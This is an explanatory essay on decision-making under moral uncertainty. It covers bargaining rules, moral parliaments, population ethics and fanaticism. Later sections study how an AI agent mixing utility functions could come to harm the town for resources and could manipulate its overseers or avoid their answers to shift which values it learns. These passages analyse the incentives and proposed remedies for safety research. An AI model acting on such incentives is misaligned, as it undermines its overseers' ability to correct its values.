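A bargaining rule can use the size of differences within each hypothesis without comparing them across hypotheses. In a bargaining problem, people can gain by cooperating but disagree about which agreement to make. What each of them gets if they fail to agree is the disagreement point. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, apply John Nash's solution to this problem to moral theories. For theories with credences p₁, p₂ and so on, choice-worthiness functions u₁, u₂ and so on, and values d₁, d₂ and so on at the disagreement point, the agent chooses the option A with the largest value of

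(u₁(A) − d₁)^p₁ × (u₂(A) − d₂)^p₂ × …

among the options that no theory ranks below the disagreement point. This is the credence-weighted Nash product.

Rescaling a utility function doesn't change which option wins. Suppose we replace u₂ with k·u₂ + c, where k is positive. The disagreement point is an outcome too, so its value becomes k·d₂ + c. The constant c cancels when we subtract, so every option's gain on the second theory is multiplied by k. This multiplies every option's product by the same positive number, k^p₂, so the ranking stays the same. In the town example, counting lives in dozens multiplies every product by about 0.88.

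Splitting a hypothesis into identical copies makes no difference either, because x^a × x^b = x^(a+b), so the bargaining rule avoids the counting problem that affects My Favourite Theory.

Nash derived the unweighted product from four conditions. The outcome must not change when anyone's utilities are rescaled or when an unchosen option is removed. No available alternative may be better for one party and worse for none, and parties in identical positions must do equally well. The weighted version drops this last condition so that parties can be weighted by credence.

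Let the disagreement point in the town example be worth 0 on both functions, which is the worst available result on each. Serve and Expand then have a product of zero, because each gives one hypothesis no gain. If lotteries are allowed, the agent can choose Mix with probability q and Serve otherwise, which is worth 10 − 2q on L and 400q on T. To maximize (10 − 2q)^0.95 × (400q)^0.05, we take logarithms and set the derivative to zero:

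0.05/q = 1.9/(10 − 2q),

so q = 0.25. The agent gives Serve a 75 per cent chance and Mix a 25 per cent chance. This lottery is worth 9.5 on L and 100 on T. If the agent instead drew a hypothesis at random according to its credences and did what was best on it, L would again get 9.5 but T only 50.

The chance of Mix is five times the agent's credence in T until Mix becomes certain at a credence of 20 per cent. Above 40 per cent, the agent includes some chance of Expand. Without lotteries, the rule works very badly here, because Mix is the only option with a product above zero and so wins even if the credence in T is one in a billion.

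When lotteries are allowed, the rule limits the influence of a high-stakes hypothesis. If every number on T were a billion times larger, the agent would choose the same lottery. If only Expand improved, to a trillion lives, while Mix still created 400, the agent would choose Serve with probability 0.95 and Expand, the best option on T, with probability 0.05, in line with its credence in T. Increasing the number of lives further would not change those probabilities.

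Like the principle of equal say, this limit is easier to defend if L and T share no real scale. If they do share one, and a trillion lives matter far more than one town, the bargain leaves out most of what the agent believes is at stake.

### What sets the fallback

People who negotiate usually have some idea of what will happen if talks fail. Nothing corresponds to this among hypotheses in one agent's mind, so the agent must choose the disagreement point, and the choice has large effects:

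| Disagreement point | Value on L | Value on T | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst available result on each | 0 | 0 | 75% Serve, 25% Mix |
| Hypothesis drawn at random by credence | 9.5 | 50 | About 87% Serve, 13% Mix |
| A bad outcome for the town | −90 | 0 | Mix |
| A disaster for the town | −300 | 0 | Expand |

In the last two rows, L has much to lose from a breakdown and T has nothing to lose, so someone bargaining for L would make large concessions. At −300, the outcome is exactly the one favoured by a hypothesis with 5 per cent credence. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt find this kind of result unsurprising in a bargain, but note that it won't reassure anyone who objects to fanaticism. The rule makes such results less likely but still allows them.

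Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider several ways to set the disagreement point, including the worst available value on each theory, the result of drawing a theory at random, and an independently chosen outcome such as doing nothing. None is clearly right. The worst available values can depend on an option that nobody would choose. If the agent could also wreck the town, at −90 on L and 0 on T, the disagreement point would move and the decision would change from a lottery to Mix, even though no theory favours wrecking the town. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt therefore prefer to take the worst values after excluding any option that another option beats on one theory and at least equals on the rest. A normalization can use the same restriction, so they don't count it as an advantage of bargaining.

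Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, offer a more principled fallback. They imagine a market in which each theory has a representative, who owns a share of the agent's resources equal to the agent's credence in that theory. If the representatives can't agree, each spends their own share as they like. Suppose Jane has credence 0.6 in a theory on which a dollar does five times as much good when spent on deworming children as on soup kitchens, and credence 0.4 in a theory on which the reverse is true. If the two theories share a unit, then under MEC she should give everything to deworming. On the market model, she gives 60 per cent to deworming and 40 per cent to soup kitchens.

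The representatives abandon this split when both can do better. In another example, Jane gives equal credence to a theory on which creating happy people is good and one on which it is wrong. She can fund fertility treatment, contraception or malaria nets. If each representative spent half the money on its favourite project, the projects would cancel each other out. The nets are good on both theories, so the representatives agree to spend everything on them.

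This fallback has a clearer rationale than the others, and it fits how some donors divide their money between causes. But it assumes that credence in a theory should confer ownership, and someone who favours MEC would deny something close to that. It also works less naturally when there is nothing to divide. For such choices, Kaczmarek and colleagues give each representative a lottery ticket whose chance of winning equals the credence in its theory, and the winner decides.

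### Random choice and separate decisions

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt see a problem in how the Nash rule treats chance. In their example, James wants to split a donation between poverty relief and animal welfare because he is unsure which matters more. If value is proportional to spending on both theories and the fallback is the worst result on each, the Nash rule lets him split the money in proportion to his credences. It also lets him toss a coin weighted by those credences and give everything to the winner, since both plans have the same expected value on each theory. People who want to split their donations probably wouldn't be equally happy with the coin. The rule avoids options that are bad in expectation on one theory, but still allows gambles that could turn out badly whichever theory is true.

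When there are only two options and the fallback is again the worst result on each theory, the rule also ignores stakes. Suppose someone has 60 per cent credence that eating meat is harmless and 40 per cent that it is as bad as cannibalism, and only slightly prefers the taste of meat. Because the theories disagree about which dish is better, the bargain is a 60 per cent chance of meat. Stakes can matter again when there is a third option. In an example from Kaczmarek and colleagues, a rescuer can save ten giraffes, save twenty canaries, or do nothing, in which case six giraffes and twelve canaries survive. The rescuer is equally unsure whether all animals count alike or a canary counts a quarter as much as a giraffe. Tossing a coin between the two rescues is worth 15 on the first view and 7.5 on the second, but doing nothing is worth 18 and 9, so the representatives agree to do nothing.

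Sometimes no such compromise exists. If the agent has 10 per cent credence in a theory that requires pushing a man in front of a trolley to save two people, and 90 per cent in one that forbids it, the lottery gives a 10 per cent chance of pushing him. One of the three philosophers finds this plausible, and another finds it "wildly unattractive". They suggest an alternative in which the representatives bargain as if the lottery were real, but the agent then takes whichever option has the highest probability. They argue that the purpose of a theory of moral uncertainty is to recommend a definite plan. Under this rule the agent does not push the man, but in the town example, where the lottery is 75 to 25, it chooses Serve, just as it would have if T had never been represented.

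The other main objection is that the recommendation depends on how much the agent decides at once. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe Jenny, who must either kill one person or let two die, and must also give a million dollars either to homeless people or to reducing the risk of human extinction. She divides her credence equally between total utilitarianism and common-sense morality. Utilitarianism slightly favours the killing and strongly favours reducing extinction risk, while common-sense morality slightly favours helping the homeless and strongly opposes the killing. Under the Nash rule, if she treats this as one decision, she should let the two die and fund the work on extinction. Each theory values that outcome at 9 on a scale from −10 to 10. If she treats it as two decisions, she should toss a coin for each, which has an expected value of 0 on both theories.

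The separate coin tosses are a serious mistake on both theories, much as Gustafsson's series of offers leaves an agent worse off on every theory. An agent using MEC with a fixed scale would avoid this problem, provided the two issues are separate according to both theories. Kaczmarek and colleagues reply that an agent's options should be the plans it can decide on now. Jenny can easily consider four combinations, so she should treat them as one decision, but nobody can choose a plan for a whole lifetime. This reply works for Jenny, but it also makes what an agent should do about its present choice depend on how far ahead it can plan.

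In their 2019 draft, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively conclude that bargaining is inferior to at least one version of MEC, and that the best case for resisting this conclusion rests on fanaticism. In the version published in 2024, as Kaczmarek and colleagues report, they find bargaining neither obviously superior nor clearly inferior. The comparison is with MEC using a statistical normalization, which also limits the influence of large numbers. Bargaining's freedom from a common scale is less of an advantage over this version, since normalization doesn't require discovering one either.

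### The moral parliament

Nick Bostrom's *Moral uncertainty – towards a solution?* (2009) combines bargaining with voting. The agent imagines a parliament where each theory has delegates in proportion to the agent's credence in it. The delegates negotiate, trade support on different issues and vote, and the agent does what the parliament decides. Bostrom presents this as a metaphor that seems roughly right, not an exact theory.

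An ordinary majority vote would give all the power to any theory with more than half the credence. Bostrom therefore has the delegates act as if each option's chance of winning equalled its share of the votes. Even a small group can then affect the result, so the majority has a reason to offer it something. In fact the agent always takes the option with the most votes, so the delegates are mistaken about the procedure. Newberry and Ord develop this version and defend the deception by pointing out that imaginary delegates can be as ignorant as we like.

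The town's parliament has 95 delegates for L and 5 for T. Without a deal, they expect a 95 per cent chance of Serve and a 5 per cent chance of Expand, worth 9.5 on L and 50 on T. They would all prefer to cast 85 votes for Serve and 15 for Mix, which they expect to be worth 9.7 on L and 60 on T. But the agent chooses the option with the most votes, which is Serve, so T's delegates don't get the 15 per cent chance of Mix they bargained for. L's delegates would accept Mix for certain only if T's delegates held at least 20 of the 100 seats.

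A small party does better when it can trade votes across many decisions. Bostrom imagines someone with 90 per cent credence in egoism and 10 per cent in total utilitarianism. The utilitarian delegates could give way on most issues in return for support on the few they consider most important, so the person might give some income to research on existential risks and otherwise live selfishly. Machine-learning researchers have tested a related idea, Nash voting, as a training method. Delegates can also respond to the stakes within a single decision. Newberry and Ord expect Kira's parliament to settle on the lentil curry, because most delegates strongly object to the pie and none strongly object to the curry.

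Newberry and Ord also argue that the parliament is better than MEC at finding compromises. Suppose Mix created only 150 lives. An agent using MEC would then not choose it at any value of s, because a lottery with an 80 per cent chance of Serve and a 20 per cent chance of Expand is just as good on L and creates 200 lives in expectation. They think a parliament could still choose an option like this when each extreme is barely acceptable to one side. But under the voting rule they prefer, delegates who don't make a deal face a lottery between the extremes. If the delegates care only about expected value, at least one side will always prefer that lottery to such a compromise. To reach one, the parliament would need delegates who dislike risk, or a different voting rule.

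Newberry and Ord acknowledge that parliaments can also make inconsistent choices. Suppose three theories have equal credence, and their rankings from best to worst are A, B, C on the first, B, C, A on the second and C, A, B on the third. Two thirds of the delegates prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. If an agent offers them one pair at a time, they can switch from A to C, from C to B and from B back to A. Separate votes can also produce a series of decisions that every theory considers worse than some other available series, because the delegates can't concede one issue in return for another. A single vote on everything the agent will ever do would solve both problems but would be far too complicated for anyone to work out.

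## How a high-stakes hypothesis takes over as resources grow

An agent that maximizes expected value on a fixed scale doesn't cycle among options as a parliament can. But a hypothesis the agent barely believes can come to determine its choices as the number of lives at stake rises. Greaves and Ord (2017), in *Moral Uncertainty about Population Axiology*, prove a result of this kind about theories that rank possible worlds containing different numbers of people. Their "expected moral value" is another name for MEC.

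### What happens in large populations

Greaves and Ord compare the Total View, the theory of value behind total utilitarianism, with most of its published rivals. Their simplest case is the choice whether to add one person whose life is worth living but below average.

| View | Value of a world | Effect of the extra person as the population grows |
|---|---|---|
| Total | Average well-being × number of people | Stays at the person's own well-being |
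| Average | Average well-being | Shrinks towards 0 |
| Variable value | Average well-being (or a rising function of it) × a function of population that levels off | Shrinks towards 0 |
| Presentist | Total well-being of people who already exist | 0 |
| Necessitarian | Total well-being of people who will exist whatever the agent does | 0 |

The arithmetic is easy to follow for the Total and Average Views. Suppose n people have an average well-being of 10 and the newcomer would have 1. The total rises by 1, and the average falls by 9/(n + 1). Let one unit on the Average View be worth k units on the Total View. An agent with credence 0.01 in the Total View and 0.99 in the Average View then expects a change of

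0.01 − 0.99 × 9k/(n + 1),

which is positive once n + 1 exceeds 891k. If k is 1, the Total View decides the matter in any population above about 900. If k is a million, it does so above 891 million, well below the number of people now alive.

In two other cases, the Total View's stakes grow while its rivals' stakes stay bounded. In the first, the present generation could gain a little well-being by running a small risk of human extinction. The expected loss on the Total View is proportional to the number of people who could live later, but the gain never exceeds a fixed amount on any rival view that favours taking the risk. In the second, people could make a sacrifice to settle other planets. The sacrifice is the same however many planets the settlers eventually reach, but the gain on the Total View rises with each one.

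In all three cases, the ratio of the Total View's stakes to its rivals' stakes goes to infinity as the population grows. So for any credence in the Total View above zero, there is a population size beyond which its preferred option always has the higher expected value.

The proof works for any exchange rate between the theories that doesn't change with the size of the population. If k rose in step with n, the population would never reach 891k. The proof also doesn't establish how large the population must be. If we match the Total and Average Views in a world of 10¹⁰⁰ people, k is 10¹⁰⁰, and no population we could expect to see would be large enough.

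Greaves and Ord estimate what happens with realistic numbers. They compare the Total View with a person-affecting view, which counts only people who already exist or will exist anyway, and give a unit of well-being for an existing person the same value on both. Suppose humanity can expect another million years, with 7 billion people born per century, or 70 trillion future lives in all. If everyone now alive gave up 0.1 per cent of their lifetime well-being to cut the risk of extinction by one in 100,000, they would lose the equivalent of 7 million lives, for an expected gain of 700 million. The net gain on the Total View is 99 times the loss on the person-affecting view, so the Total View prevails if the agent's credence in it is more than about a hundredth of its credence in the person-affecting view.

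For space settlement, Greaves and Ord suppose 100,000 new planets, each inhabited for 200,000 years by a tenth as many people as Earth, at half the quality of life. The present generation gives up a tenth of its quality of life for a century. The gain is then 100 million times the loss. These figures are guesses, but the ratio is so large that a thousandfold error would hardly matter. The choice of unit matters more. They say that "all bets are off" if the agent uses a statistical normalization instead of matching the views on existing people.

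### Which population views escape

In the extinction and settlement cases, a rival view can avoid being outweighed by the Total View only if the loss it assigns to the Total View's choice also grows without limit. A "Reverse Total View", which puts a minus sign in front of the total, would meet this condition, but nobody believes it. Greaves and Ord doubt that any serious candidate meets it, with one partial exception. However, a view that counts only suffering would also meet it if every new settlement brought some suffering.

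Their exception is the family of critical-level views, on which an extra life adds its well-being minus some fixed level α. The Total View is the member of this family with α = 0. Suppose an agent has credence 0.4 in the Total View and 0.1 in a view with critical level α. For a world of N people with total well-being W, these two contribute

0.4·W + 0.1·(W − α·N) = 0.5·(W − (α/5)·N).

The agent acts as if it had credence 0.5 in a single view with critical level α/5. In large populations this averaged view dominates the agent's choices, and it may conflict with the Total View. If the additional lives would be mediocre, or if the agent has a lot of credence in high critical levels, the averaged view favours a small population as strongly as it would otherwise favour a large one.

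Greaves and Ord leave out theories that fail to rank some worlds or that rank them in a cycle, so their result doesn't cover agents with credence in such theories. But some views that don't add up value person by person may still rank options as if they did. Tarsney and Thomas (2020), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, consider a large background population that the agent's choices don't affect. Adding m people with well-being w to a background of N people with average a changes the overall average by m(w − a)/(N + m). While m is small beside N, this is nearly proportional to m(w − a), the formula for a critical-level view with α = a. The Average View then ranks the agent's options as that critical-level view does. Tarsney and Thomas argue that real background populations may be large enough for this to matter in practice.

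MEC also leads to a version of Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion. For any world of very happy people, the agent will prefer some far larger world in which every life is barely above the averaged critical level, however little credence it has in critical-level views. Greaves and Ord think this is a better reason to modify MEC at the extremes than their results about extinction and settlement, where a reasonable credence in the Total View is at least 1 per cent.

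### The town when lives become cheap

Let R be the number of new lives that the town's budget could create instead. On T, Expand is worth R, Mix 0.4R and Serve nothing. On L, Expand is still worth 0, Mix 8 and Serve 10. Suppose the agent set s at 0.01 by range normalization when R was 1000 and has kept that scale since. With credences of 0.95 in L and 0.05 in T, the sums are 0.0005R for Expand, 7.6 + 0.0002R for Mix and 9.5 for Serve.

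| R | Serve | Mix | Expand | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1000 | 9.5 | 7.8 | 0.5 | Serve |
| 10,000 | 9.5 | 9.6 | 5 | Mix |
| 25,000 | 9.5 | 12.6 | 12.5 | Mix |
| 30,000 | 9.5 | 13.6 | 15 | Expand |
| 1,000,000 | 9.5 | 207.6 | 500 | Expand |

Serve wins until R reaches 9,500, Mix wins until about 25,300, and Expand wins from then on. The agent's beliefs about value are the same in every row. If its credence in T were one in a million instead of one in twenty, the thresholds would be about 500 million and 1.3 billion lives. Those thresholds are much higher, but sixteen doublings of R would make up the difference. An agent that repeated the range normalization at each R would set s to 10/R and always choose Serve.

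R rises when lives become cheaper to create, but a larger budget doesn't raise it if prices and the town's needs stay the same. With ten times the money, the agent could meet those needs in full and spend the rest on new lives. Spending the town's share on lives too would create only 1000 more, a gain of 0.5 after weighting, against a loss of 9.5. So a richer agent doesn't necessarily abandon the town.

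The town is in danger when the agent can gain resources by harming it. No decision can gain or lose more than 10 points on L, or 9.5 after weighting, but there is no such limit on T. Suppose a venture would take everything from the town and has one chance in fifty of bringing in enough resources for another million lives. Its expected gain on T, after weighting, is 0.02 × 500 = 10, which is more than the 9.5 at stake on L, so the agent goes ahead. For a billion lives, one chance in 52,000 would be enough. Each success makes larger ventures possible, which raises the stakes on T while those on L stay the same. The agent therefore seeks resources mainly because of T, and T has more influence on its choices as the possible gains grow.

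### A weight sets a price

Abram Demski's *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* discusses Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to diverge from its target when someone optimizes it hard, and asks whether an AI can avoid this problem by averaging over many candidate utility functions. Demski argues that a function's weight determines only the rate at which the agent trades it against the others. Because the weight reserves no share of the resources, a hypothesis with 95 per cent of the credence is not guaranteed roughly 95 per cent of the outcome.

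In Demski's first rough analysis, the true utility function needs more than half the weight to be guaranteed any consideration. Suppose every function runs from 0 to 1 and the true one has weight 0.4. An outcome that scores 0 on the true function and 1 on all the others has a weighted sum of 0.6, which beats the 0.4 for an outcome that scores 1 on the true function and 0 on the others. In the town example, L has 95 per cent of the weight when R is 1000 and the two ranges are equal. As R rises, T's range grows, which has the same effect as giving T more weight. L loses its guarantee at R = 19,000, where T can add as much to the sum as L can.

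The town still does fairly well until R passes 25,300, because Mix is good on both hypotheses. Demski expects similar overlap among functions that an AI learns from the same human behaviour, which should make the usual result better than the worst case. But overlap isn't guaranteed. A comment under the essay imagines an AI that gives equal probability to two goals, maximizing paperclips and maximizing staples. The AI has no reason to make half of each. It might look for an object that serves as both, but if such an object takes much more material, the AI will do better by filling the universe with whichever of the two takes less.

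The agent goes to an extreme because its weighted sum is linear. If we plot every available outcome by its values on L and T, outcomes with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line. The agent chooses the available point on the line with the highest sum. When the outer edge of the available outcomes is also straight, that point is one end of the edge, unless the edge and the line are parallel. For example, if each tenth of the budget bought one point on L, the agent would give the town everything while R was below 19,000 and nothing once R was above it. Mix can win in the actual example because the first 60 per cent of the budget buys 8 of the 10 points, which puts a corner in the edge.

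Armstrong defends going to extremes in some cases. In *When Goodharting is optimal*, a robot is unsure whether it should spend its time on the left square or the right one, and it maximizes expected reward by going to the likelier square and staying there. Before anyone knew which square was likelier, this plan would have had a higher expected reward, on either reward function, than moving back and forth, which wastes turns. Armstrong gives several reasons why such results still alarm us. The right reward function may get too little probability or be missing from the candidates altogether, which he thinks is probably the most important problem to solve. Our real values also have diminishing returns, so twice as much friendship doesn't make up for a world with no fun. If the robot's rewards diminish even slightly with each visit and it discounts the future, the best plan keeps returning to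 both squares.

He makes the same reply to Demski. The rule about half the weight applies only if the true function is roughly linear in resources. If value falls steeply when something essential is lost, the agent will usually avoid losing it.

This helps the town only to a limited extent. Suppose the value on L is 10 times the square root of the share of its budget that the town receives. The sum is then highest when that share is (9500/R)². The town gets a quarter of its budget at R = 19,000 and less than a ten-thousandth at R = 1,000,000. If the value on L dropped steeply below some minimum level of supplies, the town would keep that minimum for longer, but T would outweigh any finite drop once R was large enough. Uncertainty about how quickly returns diminish makes the town's position worse. As a reader of Armstrong's essay suggested, the candidate whose returns diminish most slowly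 will probably dominate the average. Armstrong answered that the agent should renormalize the candidates.

*Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart* builds the non-linear terms into the mixture. Some variables add value, others are necessary for anything else to count, and others are disastrous if negative. Misjudging how many important variables there are of each kind then does fairly little harm. But if the designers leave out a variable, or treat a necessary one as merely desirable, the agent may sacrifice it completely, so the protection depends on the designers already knowing a good deal about what must not be lost.

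### Steering towards the higher score

An agent that learns its values from people can also increase a hypothesis's influence by affecting what it learns. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, considers an agent that chooses the action a with the largest value of

Σ_w P(w | a) · Σ_u P(u is correct | w) · u(w),

where w ranges over possible worlds and u over candidate utility functions. The agent's credence in each function depends on the world it ends up in, including what people tell it there. Its own actions affect which world that is.

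In Armstrong's example, an agent gives even odds to a function that counts cakes as good and one that counts deaths as good. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it knows that if it asks its programmers what is right, they will answer "cake". If it asks, it will bake one cake and score 1, but if it stays undecided, it will cause three deaths and score 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, so it avoids asking. If it could instead bake three cakes or cause one death, it would be eager to ask, and would even give something up to get the answer. Armstrong calls this motivated value selection.

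The choice of unit determines whether the agent asks the question. Multiplying the function that counts deaths by k leaves every preference it represents unchanged, but it makes causing three deaths without asking worth 1.5k. The agent avoids the question if k is more than two thirds and asks it if k is less.

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) describes a child who will adopt whichever career a parent recommends. Being a banker scores 10 on the banker's reward function, and being a doctor scores 1 on the doctor's. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child maximizes reward by asking the mother. If the banker's scores were divided by 20, the child would ask the father instead.

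As R grew, the agent with the town would face the same temptation. Suppose it could influence whether its overseers eventually told it that L or T was correct. At R = 1000 and s = 0.01, it would score 10 either way, so it would gain nothing by interfering. At R = 1,000,000, it would score 10 if it learned L and 10,000 if it learned T. Raising the probability of hearing "T" by one percentage point would be worth about 100, ten times the value of meeting all the town's needs. An agent that began with a fair normalization and kept it would therefore acquire a reason to manipulate its overseers as R grew.

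To remove this incentive, Armstrong proposes a condition called "conservation of expected ethics". The agent may expect to learn, but none of its actions may change its expected final credence in any utility function. The condition must also hold given any fact about the world. Otherwise, an agent that expected to hear "the right goal is the harder one" could still gain by avoiding the message, even though its expected credence in each goal stayed at one half. He also offers a different design, which compensates the agent whenever its utility function changes, so that it gains nothing by causing or preventing the change.

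Armstrong and colleagues show why keeping the averages fixed isn't enough. In their example, an agent is about to play chess, and a coin toss will decide whether it plays white and is rewarded if white wins, or plays black and is rewarded if black wins. Before the toss, the agent can swap the rewards but not the sides, so that it is rewarded when it loses. Each reward function still has a probability of one half, but the agent will make the swap because losing on purpose is much easier than winning. Armstrong and colleagues therefore prefer a learning process in which the correct reward function depends only on facts that the agent cannot change. The agent can then learn which reward function is correct without being able to influence the answer, however the functions are scaled.

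### Bounded views and the best possible futures

T takes over because the stakes on L have a limit, so it matters how many plausible hypotheses resemble T and how many resemble L. *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) examines which moral views imply that a wide range of futures would be nearly as good as the best one humanity could achieve. On views on which value is linear in resources, very few futures are that good. Our descendants could affect about 20 billion galaxies, so an ideal civilization confined to the Milky Way would achieve only one part in 20 billion of the possible value. The resources would also have to go to almost exactly the right things, since the best uses are probably far better than most others.

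Putting an upper bound on value may not change this. If the bound applies to the value of the whole universe, which may contain vast numbers of other civilizations, humanity can change the total only slightly. Over such a small range, a curve that levels off is nearly straight, so the view is linear in practice. The bound makes a practical difference only if it applies to the value humanity adds and is low enough to approach. Even then, if the view scores good and bad things separately, a tiny proportion of bad things spread over many galaxies can cancel most of the value. Moorhouse and MacAskill find only one kind of view that is easily satisfied. It subtracts the bad from the good before applying a low bound, and they consider it implausible. On such a view, adding a single happy solar system to a future with a million galaxies of good things and a million of bad ones could take that future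 from worthless to nearly ideal.

They then give equal credence to three utilitarian views. "Common-sense utopia" is a future with about a hundred billion free and happy people alive at any one time.

| Future | Unbounded | Bounded above and below | Bounded above only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best feasible | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Common-sense utopia | 0.0001 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Worst feasible | −1 | −1 | −10,000 |

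These numbers set the gap between extinction and the best feasible future to the same size on every view. Moorhouse and MacAskill stress that this choice is arbitrary, and compare it with others. Their pairwise method makes bad things equally bad on the unbounded view and the view bounded only from above, and makes the best future equally good on the two bounded views. With the figures in the table, this multiplies every value on the unbounded view by 10,000. A common-sense utopia is then worth 1 on that view, close to the 0.8 it is worth on the others, but the best feasible future is worth 10,000.

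The effect on decisions is large. Suppose a cautious plan has a 90 per cent chance of common-sense utopia and a 5 per cent chance each of the best future and extinction. An ambitious plan has a 70 per cent chance of the best future, a 20 per cent chance of extinction and a 10 per cent chance of dystopia. If dystopia means the worst feasible future, the units in the table give the cautious plan an expected value of 0.53 and the ambitious one −333, because dystopia counts for so much on the third view. Under the pairwise method, the cautious plan scores about 167 and the ambitious one about 1,667. Moorhouse and MacAskill find that variance normalization puts the cautious plan slightly ahead.

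The variance and pairwise methods, which they find the most plausible, both make the gap between extinction and the best future larger on the unbounded view than on either bounded view. They conclude that the unbounded view should have more influence over choices among options that are all better than extinction, though they don't press any strong conclusion about comparisons between theories. This caution is reasonable because the figures are illustrative and the variance result depends on which futures the agent considers likely.

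Moorhouse and MacAskill use the history of astronomy to argue against fixing the scale by the best and worst feasible futures. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realize that the universe we could affect was more than a billion times larger than they had thought. On hearing this, someone who used such a scale would have had to cut the weight of the unbounded view by a factor of more than a billion, at least for choices whose effects were of a known size. Moorhouse and MacAskill call this absurd. But with a fixed unit, the same news would have multiplied the greatest possible stakes on the unbounded view by more than a billion, and an agent with almost no credence in that view might have had to reorganize all its plans around distant galaxies.

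## The case for letting small probabilities of vast stakes decide

Many philosophers think something is wrong with a decision rule that leads an agent to reorganize all its plans around a hypothesis it barely believes. A few defend such rules. They call a rule fanatical if, for any certain good and any probability above zero, there is some finite payoff large enough that the rule ranks that chance of it above the certain good. Maximizing expected value is fanatical whenever value has no upper limit. But the best arguments for fanaticism don't assume that agents should maximize expected value, so adopting a different rule isn't enough to avoid them.

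### Fifty thousand good trades

In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for one that gives ten years with probability 0.999 and nothing otherwise. He then offers a hundred years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each trade multiplies the years by ten and the chance of getting them by 0.999.

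| Trades accepted | Years of happy life | Chance of getting them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Certain |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 100 | 10¹⁰⁰ | 90.5% |
| 693 | 10⁶⁹³ | 50% |
| 10,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ | 1 in 22,000 |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ | 1 in 5 × 10²¹ |

Every trade looks excellent, yet someone who accepts all 50,000 will almost certainly die that night.

The argument has two premises. The first is that a large enough gain in payoff always makes up for a slight loss of probability, so each ticket is better than the one before. The second is transitivity, which makes the last ticket better than the first. Since the chain can continue until the probability is as low as we like, fanaticism follows. The exact numbers don't matter, because a cautious person who demanded a million times as many years for each trade would still end up with almost no chance of living.

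This leaves three positions, and Beckstead and Thomas find all of them hard to accept:

- Recklessness, which is nearly the same as fanaticism, means accepting that the last ticket is better than the first.
- Timidity means that, at some point in the chain, no gain is large enough to justify the next slight loss of probability.
- Non-transitivity means that each ticket is better than the one before, but the last is not better than the first.

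They concentrate on the first two. Timidity can require rejecting an apparent improvement, though it may seem sensible because a person could just stop trading at some point. Suppose a timid theory ranks a 10 per cent chance of saving 1,000 lives at least as high as a 9.9 per cent chance of saving any number, however large. Change the 10 per cent chance so that, if it comes up, it saves 10,000 lives in 99 cases out of 100 and 999 in the remaining case. That is surely an improvement. Repeat the change, each time multiplying the larger number by ten and subtracting one from the smaller. After a thousand changes, there is a 9.9 per cent chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ lives and no chance of saving anyone otherwise. If every change was an improvement, this is better than the original chance, so the timid theory is wrong.

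Timidity also makes choices depend on distant events. Suppose an agent can create some lives with a tiny probability, or a trillion times as many with a trillion times the probability. The second option seems obviously better. Now suppose that, in the cases where the second option would succeed, another galaxy will contain as many lives as the first option could create, whatever the agent does. If we count those lives, the second option offers a vastly larger total than the first at a slightly lower probability. A timid theory must refuse some trade of this kind, so it will sometimes rank the second option no higher than the first because of lives the agent can't affect.

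Timidity also doesn't rule out every long shot. If there is a limit to how good the world can be, a utopia with a glorious history may be so close to it that helping everyone alive would add almost nothing. It might be better to help a few people in a way that works only if a wild conspiracy theory about that history is true, because in that case the world is far from the limit and helping them adds more.

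One reply is to decline to choose among the three positions. *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool* (2024) treats decision theory as a tool that fails when values are huge, and that people can set aside when it leads to paradox. That may suit a person, but an agent built to follow a rule would need another rule for when to stop following it, and its choices along the devil's chain would still be reckless, timid or non-transitive.

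### The costs of refusing

*In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2022) starts with a choice between two charities for a $2,000 donation. One will certainly prevent one death from malaria, and the other will fund research into computing with positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the far future. The research has a tiny chance of making infinitely many blissful lives possible. Wilkinson concludes that the research is the better option, however small the chance.

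He gives little weight to the intuition against this, because people judge small probabilities badly. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false-positive rate of 1 in 100 as on evidence with a rate of 1 in a million. Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* accepts the warning about first intuitions but still regards cases like the positronium research as counterexamples to expected value theory.

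Wilkinson concedes that someone might reject the first premise of the chain argument, so he adds other arguments. Suppose someone thinks that a one-in-a-million chance of saving lives, however many, is never better than saving 100 lives for certain. They might still think that some such gamble is better than saving one life for certain. But if both numbers of lives are multiplied by 100, they must reject the gamble, even though the structure of the choice is the same and every life counts equally. If they instead think the gamble can't beat any certain good, however small, then somewhere between one in a million and certainty there must be two probabilities, as close together as we like, such that no payoff at the lower one beats any payoff at the higher one. A chance of saving a trillion lives would then be no better than a very slightly higher chance of a second's pleasure.

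His next argument uses stochastic dominance. On this principle, one gamble is better than another if it has at least as high a chance of reaching every level of value, and a higher chance of reaching some level. Suppose a safe option adds v to the value of the world, and a risky one adds V with probability ε. The world also contains an unknown amount of value B that the agent can't affect, such as the value of events in ancient Egypt. The safe option raises the total to a level u that B alone would miss only if B falls short by v or less. The risky option does so with probability ε if B falls short by V or less. The risky option is therefore at least as likely to reach u when

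P(u − v ≤ B < u) ≤ ε·P(u − V ≤ B < u).

If V is large enough and B is spread widely enough, with tails that thin out slowly, this holds at every level. Someone who denies fanaticism must then prefer the risky option because they are uncertain about ancient Egypt, even if they would not prefer it otherwise.

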